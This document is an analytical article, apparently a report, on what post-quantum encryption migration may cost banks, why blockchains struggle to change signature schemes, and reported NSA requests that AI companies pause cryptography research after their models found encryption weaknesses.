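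The pilot didn't cover signatures, so LGT still had the harder part of the work to do. But the pilot gave some protection to customers whose browsers supported the new method. HSBC's customers, by contrast, cannot tell whether their encryption will change.

Banks also depend on the payment networks. The pressure from Swift that Meghji described dates from September or earlier, so it cannot have been a response to the autumn's warnings. Meghji also wrote that adversaries were already collecting encrypted financial traffic. If so, banks had a good reason to change how they agree on encryption keys even before the warnings.

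Visa, Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase disclosed attacks in November. These were general cyber security incidents and do not show how far any of the three had got with new encryption.

### What the migration might cost

Boston Consulting Group estimated that the transition would cost banks worldwide about $12 billion if it were more orderly and up to $25 billion if they had to complete it in less time, the Financial Times reported. Banks could face the higher cost even if the official deadlines stay the same, because supervisors can ask them to move faster without changing the deadlines. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that central banks and regulators feared earlier deadlines would cause panic.

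BCG estimated that migration would cost British banks alone $625 million to $1.2 billion, according to *AI威胁银行加密安全 英央行敦促加速后量子升级* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. Each figure is about 5% of the corresponding worldwide figure, so the British range probably describes the same two cases, an orderly migration and a rushed one, rather than uncertainty about a single plan.

The news reports don't explain how BCG reached its figures, including which banks it counted, how short the "shorter period" is, and whether the total includes suppliers' costs, which banks would pay later through higher prices. BCG also sells advice on cyber security and large technology projects, so it gains if directors take the bill seriously and hire help to avoid the larger one. The figures may still be about right, but they are too uncertain for a bank to use its share of them in a budget.

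Haste would cost more. A bank that replaces a cash machine at the end of its normal life pays little extra for new encryption, because it was going to buy a machine anyway, but a bank that replaces it five years early loses five years of use. Banks in a hurry would also bid against each other for the same specialists.

The table shows BCG's figures alongside two others. *AI Raises Specter of a Cryptographic Y2K* (Daly, 2026) cites a Citi Institute report for an estimate of the cost of repairing software before the year 2000. The research firm Gartner made the estimate at the time.

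| Estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| BCG, orderly migration | Banks worldwide | About $12 billion |
| BCG, rushed migration | Banks worldwide | Up to $25 billion |
| BCG | UK banks | $625 million to $1.2 billion |
| US government, 2024 | Federal agencies, without national security systems, 2025 to 2035 | About $7.1 billion |
| Gartner, for the year 2000 problem | All industries worldwide | $300 billion to $600 billion, or about $600 billion to $1.1 trillion in today's money |

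BCG's estimates look low. The US government expected its civilian agencies alone to need more than half of what BCG estimates all the world's banks would spend on an orderly migration. Even a rushed migration of the entire industry would, by BCG's estimate, cost less than a year and a half of JPMorgan Chase's technology budget, which was about $18 billion in 2025. Either encryption is a fairly small part of banks' technology spending, or BCG has left out a lot of the cost.

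Most companies had not begun to spend the money. Mark Horvath of Gartner told Daly that only about 15% of the companies Gartner works with were taking the threat seriously, setting aside funds and starting to migrate. That figure covers Gartner's clients in general, not just banks.

### The complaint about arsonists

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, compared paying AI companies for protection against AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026). EconoTimes' *JPMorgan CEO Links Frontier AI Use to Higher Cyber-Defense Costs* (2026) places the remark at an event in November, which was before the NSA's warning of 2 December. Dimon was talking about using the most advanced AI models for cyber defence, not about replacing encryption.

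The Financial Times first reported the remark on 6 December, citing people familiar with the event. *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* (Dong, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report, adds that Dimon spoke a few days after a major outage in JPMorgan's consumer business. The heads of two other large banks said privately that they also resented paying for frontier models to repair weaknesses the same technology had exposed. An adviser to big American banks thought "annoyed" was too mild a word for how executives felt.

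One chief executive's bank had switched to cheaper AI models for almost all its work, such as summarising documents, but not for defending itself against the weaknesses that frontier laboratories had exposed. This is better evidence for the complaint than Dimon's joke. For cyber defence, the bank apparently felt it had to buy the best model available, because attackers might have it too.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had taken steps that were "pro-safety and commercially costly". As an example, he said it had delayed the release of its Mythos model this year so that more defensive work could be done first. Mythos had reportedly exposed thousands of serious flaws in the main operating systems. The delay gave banks time to fix their software but didn't reduce the cost of the fixes, which was their complaint.

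The complaint applies less well to encryption. NIST's post-quantum algorithms are free to use, and a bank doesn't need a frontier model to install them. Most of the money for a migration will go to the bank's own staff, consultants, hardware makers and software suppliers. AI companies may sell some help finding old algorithms in old programs, but that would be a small share of the cost.

An executive at a large American bank expected updating its systems to cost more than the savings it had promised from AI. An investor in European banks told the Financial Times it was clearly possible that cyber security costs would cancel out the savings banks expected from AI. If they meant encryption alone, both views are hard to reconcile with BCG's estimate of $25 billion, because a large bank's share of that is modest next to its technology budget. They were more likely counting everything banks now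 spend on defence against AI. Another executive said nobody could yet judge the final size of the threat or the cost of dealing with it.

### Why no company can upgrade a blockchain by itself

Unlike a bank, Bitcoin has no directors who can order a change to its encryption. Its blockchain is a public list of every payment, and thousands of computers around the world keep copies and check each new payment against shared rules. One rule is that coins move only if someone signs the payment with the secret key that controls them. Bitcoin has no customer records to check or passwords to reset, so anyone who can produce the signature can spend the coins.

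A cryptocurrency network has to accept a new signature algorithm before anyone can use it. Programmers can write the software, but the people who run the network's computers choose whether to install it. If they disagree badly enough, the ledger can split into two versions with different records of who owns what. Hardly anyone opposed Taproot, an upgrade that added a new kind of signature to Bitcoin, but it still took almost four years from proposal to activation in 2021.

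Holders then have to move their coins to addresses that use the new algorithm. Bitcoin handles roughly half a million transactions a day. If 50 million addresses each needed one transaction, moving them all would take about 100 days, even if the network processed no other transactions. Owners who have died or lost their keys can't move their coins. The network would have to either leave those coins open to theft or freeze them, which would break Bitcoin's promise that nobody can interfere with a holder's money.

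The size of ML-DSA keys and signatures is also a problem for Bitcoin. A simple payment takes up about 140 units of a block, the batch in which the network records payments, and a block has room for one million units. With an ML-DSA public key and signature, the same payment would take up about 1,050 units, so a block would hold about 950 such payments instead of about 7,000, unless Bitcoin's users also agreed to make blocks bigger. A dispute over block size split Bitcoin in 2017.

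Like a bank, a cryptocurrency exchange can upgrade its website and logins and correct customer accounts, but the coins it holds on a blockchain follow that network's rules. The issuer of a stablecoin, a token meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, can often freeze stolen tokens, but it can't change the signature system of the blockchain that records them.

### What the networks and exchanges had done

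Some of the preparation started well before October, because of the threat from quantum computers. In January 2026 the Ethereum Foundation set up a post-quantum team, and the exchange Coinbase appointed an advisory board on quantum computing whose members include Aaronson and Dan Boneh. In February Bitcoin developers added BIP 360, a design for addresses that are better protected against quantum computers, to their official list of proposals, though this doesn't mean the network will adopt it. Ethereum has an advantage in making such changes because its users are used to regular planned upgrades.

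After OpenAI's release, individual holders were advised to consider "bunker mode". For this idea, Roberts linked to a post from the account of Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation. Many Bitcoin addresses show only a fingerprint of the public key until the owner spends from them, so coins in a fresh address reveal less to an attacker. Anyone can move their coins to one without the network's approval. But spending reveals the key, so the method suits long-term savings better than everyday payments.

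Haseeb Qureshi's proposals for the cryptocurrency networks themselves included a second signature system. It would leave a bulky backup copy of everyone's transactions, from which a blockchain could recover if the main signatures failed. Roberts didn't know whether this would work. A backup would help establish who owned what, but people would still have to agree on when to switch to it, probably during a panic. Giving a small group the power to decide quickly would solve that problem, but many holders bought cryptocurrency to avoid that kind of control.

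A visible theft may come too late to serve as the signal. Roberts noted that a thief could hide a working method by carrying out a series of small thefts. Holders might blame each one on a stolen password.

On 4 December EconoTimes reported that the chief executive of the exchange Bitget was urging the cryptocurrency industry to build cryptographic agility, the ability to switch cryptographic methods easily. Exchanges can do this in their own systems immediately, but Bitcoin's thousands of independent participants would have to agree on a way to change its signatures before a change is needed.

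## Restrictions on AI research into cryptography

While the US National Security Agency (NSA) was urging organisations to replace their encryption, it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, including the search for weaknesses in that encryption. It also asked them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The New York Times reported the request on 3 December, citing people familiar with the matter. Neither the companies nor the agency had publicly confirmed or denied it, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

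### How the accounts differ

Reuters published a fuller account on 6 December, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed sources said that Google had also paused its cryptography research almost entirely in November, and one said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. These dates fit Faisal's summary, which puts the NSA's request weeks before the rumours about RSA, so the agency was not reacting to the panic those rumours caused.

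The October date is a little puzzling, because Anthropic sent out drafts of its lattice papers in mid-November and published them two weeks later. The company may have finished that research before the pause, or the pause may not have covered it.

A third account leaves more doubt about whether the research stopped. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios, reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them had. It also reported that private talks had been under way since the summer, and that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

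OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the undisclosed findings in their joint statement of 5 December but did not mention a pause. The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). This may not be a denial that it asked for a pause, since an agency could request one in a small field and still believe that it was not slowing technology down.

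| Account | Which companies paused | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 3 December, as Faisal summarises it | The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | People familiar with the matter |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | No mention of a pause | Public statement |
| Reuters, 6 December, in Geo News | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Two unnamed people |
| VandeHei, 6 December | Unclear whether all the companies agreed | No named sources |
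| NSA, 8 December, in The Straits Times | No company named | Public statement |

Most likely, the NSA did ask and at least some work stopped. OpenAI could easily have denied the story when Reuters contacted it, but it referred Reuters to the joint statement and declined to say more.

Soghoian goes further than Reuters, writing that the NSA has "shut down" the research. The difference matters because a company can in principle decline a request, but it matters less than it would have a year earlier. In June Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a presidential directive that barred foreign nationals from using them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). That month OpenAI limited its new model to customers the administration had approved. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several other models without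 saying so publicly. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has a strong reason to agree to a pause.

### The rules the NSA has proposed

The NSA has given the companies proposed rules for future research, according to the Reuters report. People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would see any significant code-breaking finding first. AI companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms.

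Reuters could not establish whether the government intends these as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The NSA sets rules for classified and military systems, not for private research. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled exports of cryptography.

Security clearances are common for company staff who work on government secrets, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Foreign citizens generally cannot get them, and American AI companies employ many foreign experts. The companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve the work for Americans. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to research they had done themselves. They could still take what they knew to an employer in another country.

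A first look would do researchers little harm if the NSA had 30 days to comment, but if the agency could hold a finding indefinitely, it would in effect have the power to classify mathematics. A milder arrangement existed in the early 1980s, when some American academics voluntarily sent the NSA their cryptography papers before publication and could publish them over the agency's objections.

Reuters said a clearance requirement could be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and eventually failed to control the use and export of strong encryption programs. Daniel J. Bernstein, the critic of ML-KEM's supporters, was among those who fought those controls, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled in his favour on free-speech grounds. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the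 rehearing. The law on how far the government can restrict such work therefore remains unsettled. A voluntary pause also keeps the question out of court, because a company that agrees to a request has no grounds to sue.

### The argument for restriction

If someone published a method of breaking common encryption, attackers would have years to use it, because migration is slow. Even a British bank that met every date in the NCSC's timetable might have some of its most important systems on the old algorithms until the end of 2030.

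This is a strong argument for keeping methods secret, but it does not by itself justify stopping the research, since a company can study a weakness without publishing it. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials also fear theft by China, which could use the companies' work to make progress of its own. If the companies do not find a method, China cannot steal it from them. The companies are responsible for their own security, and the NSA said on 8 December that foreign spies were "actively targeting" their technology and staff.

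The companies reportedly believe they could succeed with enough computing power, which strengthens this argument. If they are right, a company that continues is partly choosing to create something dangerous, which it then has to guard until banks and governments have migrated.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accepted that the government should control such work. In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide that it should determine "who sees what when". He was endorsing the government's right to decide, but not necessarily a halt to the research. This was a concession from a company that in June had objected to government approval of its customers becoming "the long-term default". However, Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential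 restrictions* that prominent industry figures and independent experts thought research controls would harm national security.

### Whether mathematics can be contained

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award in 2012, accepts caution about disclosure but opposes slowing discovery. In her Fortune article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she welcomed closer work between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and agreed that people may need time to assess a finding and protect systems before it becomes public. But she argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She concluded that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries, which OpenAI and Anthropic cited in their own statement. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells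 encryption products, but that interest doesn't obviously favour either side of this dispute.

History mostly supports her argument, although secrets have sometimes lasted longer than it might suggest. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, discovered the method now called RSA in 1973, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers at MIT found it independently four years later. IBM and the NSA knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it secret until academics rediscovered and published it around 1990. Sixteen years would be long enough for every bank in the world to migrate, but on present plans four would not.

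AI probably shortens the gap. In both historical cases, a small number of people had to have the right idea, whereas a capable model can try many ideas on many problems at once. Two companies have already succeeded, which suggests that a third could too.

Soghoian, who calls the pause unwise and expects it to fail, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead. The comparison is rough because the 90 days refer to the models' general ability, and a company might be further behind in encryption research or might not be pursuing it. The limits on American companies'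 customers would also not apply to foreign models that anyone can download.

A restriction can be useful even if it only delays a discovery. A pause that kept a method from attackers for an extra year would greatly help a bank that used the time to replace its most important systems, but not one that waited for details. A pause should therefore come with a public warning, and a long secret one would have been much harder to defend. If the private talks began in the summer, as VandeHei reports, banks spent at least ten weeks buying equipment without the warning they eventually got.

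Supporters of the pause have been least convincing about the loss of defensive research. Goldwasser, like the companies, wants algorithms to be tested by attack before they are trusted, and such testing exposed the flaw in HAWK. If the pause covers this work, candidates for future standards will get less testing just as governments are telling everyone to move quickly to new algorithms. The small team described in the New York Times might be able to continue these tests, but nobody has said what it may study. The NSA could reasonably exempt research on algorithms that are not yet in use, because publishing it early does far less harm.

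### Who should explain the findings

The case for Soghoian's proposal that NIST should speak for the government instead of the NSA rests partly on a scandal from 2013. Documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed that year that the agency had subverted Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating random numbers, so that the agency could easily decrypt communications that relied on it. In a study highlighted by Schneier (2022) in *On the Subversion of NIST by the NSA*, Nadiya Kostyuk and Susan Landau found that the affair had made some governments and companies more eager to develop their own standards.

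The scandal also weakens the case for NIST, since the subverted standard was its own. But NIST is more credible because it has no intelligence work that would benefit from a hidden weakness. It may also know more than it disclosed in its statement of 3 December. VandeHei reports that the companies informed the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, though NIST's cryptographers may not have heard about it.

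If the government took up Soghoian's idea of briefing independent cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group would be an obvious place to start. Letting its members speak freely would make it harder to keep the weak algorithm secret. If a briefed expert denies two false rumours and then declines to comment on a third, people will infer that the third is true. The government would have to agree in advance which questions the experts could answer, and accept that even careful answers would help people narrow down which algorithm is weak.

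### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it for its own use. The "equities" are the competing interests of different agencies. One agency may want to use a flaw to read a foreign government's messages, while another wants the manufacturer to fix it before criminals find it.

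The White House published the current charter in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw sends it to a secretariat run by the NSA, and the secretariat notifies the other agencies. Those with an interest have five working days to respond. A board representing about ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the CIA, then tries to agree and votes if it cannot. It considers how many people use the product and how likely others are to find the flaw, and weighs this against the flaw's value for intelligence, police or military work. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it must review the decision every year.

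Nobody designed this process for mathematical discoveries. The charter defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness in an information system or its components that someone could exploit, and an encryption algorithm is a component of nearly every information system. But a flaw is supposed to enter the process only if it is exploitable and unknown to the vendor. RSA has no single vendor, and even a much faster attack on it may still be too slow to exploit. A practical break would probably qualify, but a serious theoretical advance might not, even if everyone expected it to become practical in a few years.

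It is also unclear how the process treats a flaw that a company discovers. The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw, which would include a report from OpenAI or Anthropic. Elsewhere it refers to flaws that the government itself discovers, and it allows for agreements with private partners that limit what the government may disclose. The process binds only the government, so a company could still publish a weakness that the board had decided to keep secret, unless a separate rule or agreement prevented it. A requirement for clearances and a first look would give the government control over such publication.

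The board can also share limited information, by issuing advice on protection without describing the flaw or by informing allied governments through classified channels. This closely resembles what happened in December, when the NSA published its guidance without naming a weak algorithm and the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner. But no official has said whether the board considered the case, and the agencies could have done the same without it.

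Soghoian considers the process unbalanced. The NSA's role gives that view some support, since the agency runs the secretariat and also collects the intelligence that secret flaws make possible. Banks have an indirect voice through the Treasury, but it holds only one seat among many. A first-look rule would add to the imbalance, because the NSA could study and perhaps use a weakness before the other agencies knew about it. Sending each finding to NIST and the NSA at the same time would be an easy improvement.

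### Planning without knowing what is weak

How long the secrecy delays a bank depends on how many of its systems use the weak algorithm. Suppose a bank has ten systems, upgrades them one at a time, and takes six months on each. If only one system uses the weak algorithm and the bank knows which algorithm it is, it can fix that system first, in six months. If the bank doesn't know and chooses the order at random, fixing that system will take 33 months on average. But if all ten systems use the weak algorithm, knowing which algorithm it is would not help the bank choose where to start.

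Naming the algorithm without publishing the method would tell attackers where to search, and knowing that a solution exists is a large advantage in finding it. The government could instead brief the largest banks in confidence. That would protect the payment systems that other banks depend on, but smaller banks would have to guess which algorithm was affected. Outsiders might also identify it by watching which algorithm the briefed banks replaced first.

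Investors are guessing too. After the joint statement of 5 December, Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and then lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The companies had not said whether the findings affected the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures, so the statement gave investors little reason to move the price in either direction.

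Other governments are in a similar position to the smaller banks. Most do not belong to the intelligence partnership through which Britain learned of the discovery. It is not publicly known whether the European Central Bank or the regulators in Hong Kong and Switzerland have been briefed. Regulators that have not been briefed must rely on the NSA's word when deciding how hard to press their banks. They can follow the general advice to migrate, but they cannot judge whether a bank that plans to finish in 2030 is moving fast enough.

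The American restrictions also give those governments a reason to fund their own research, which would spread knowledge of the weaknesses. If they respond to the secrecy by developing their own standards, as some did after the 2013 scandal, an international bank would have to support and update several sets of algorithms.
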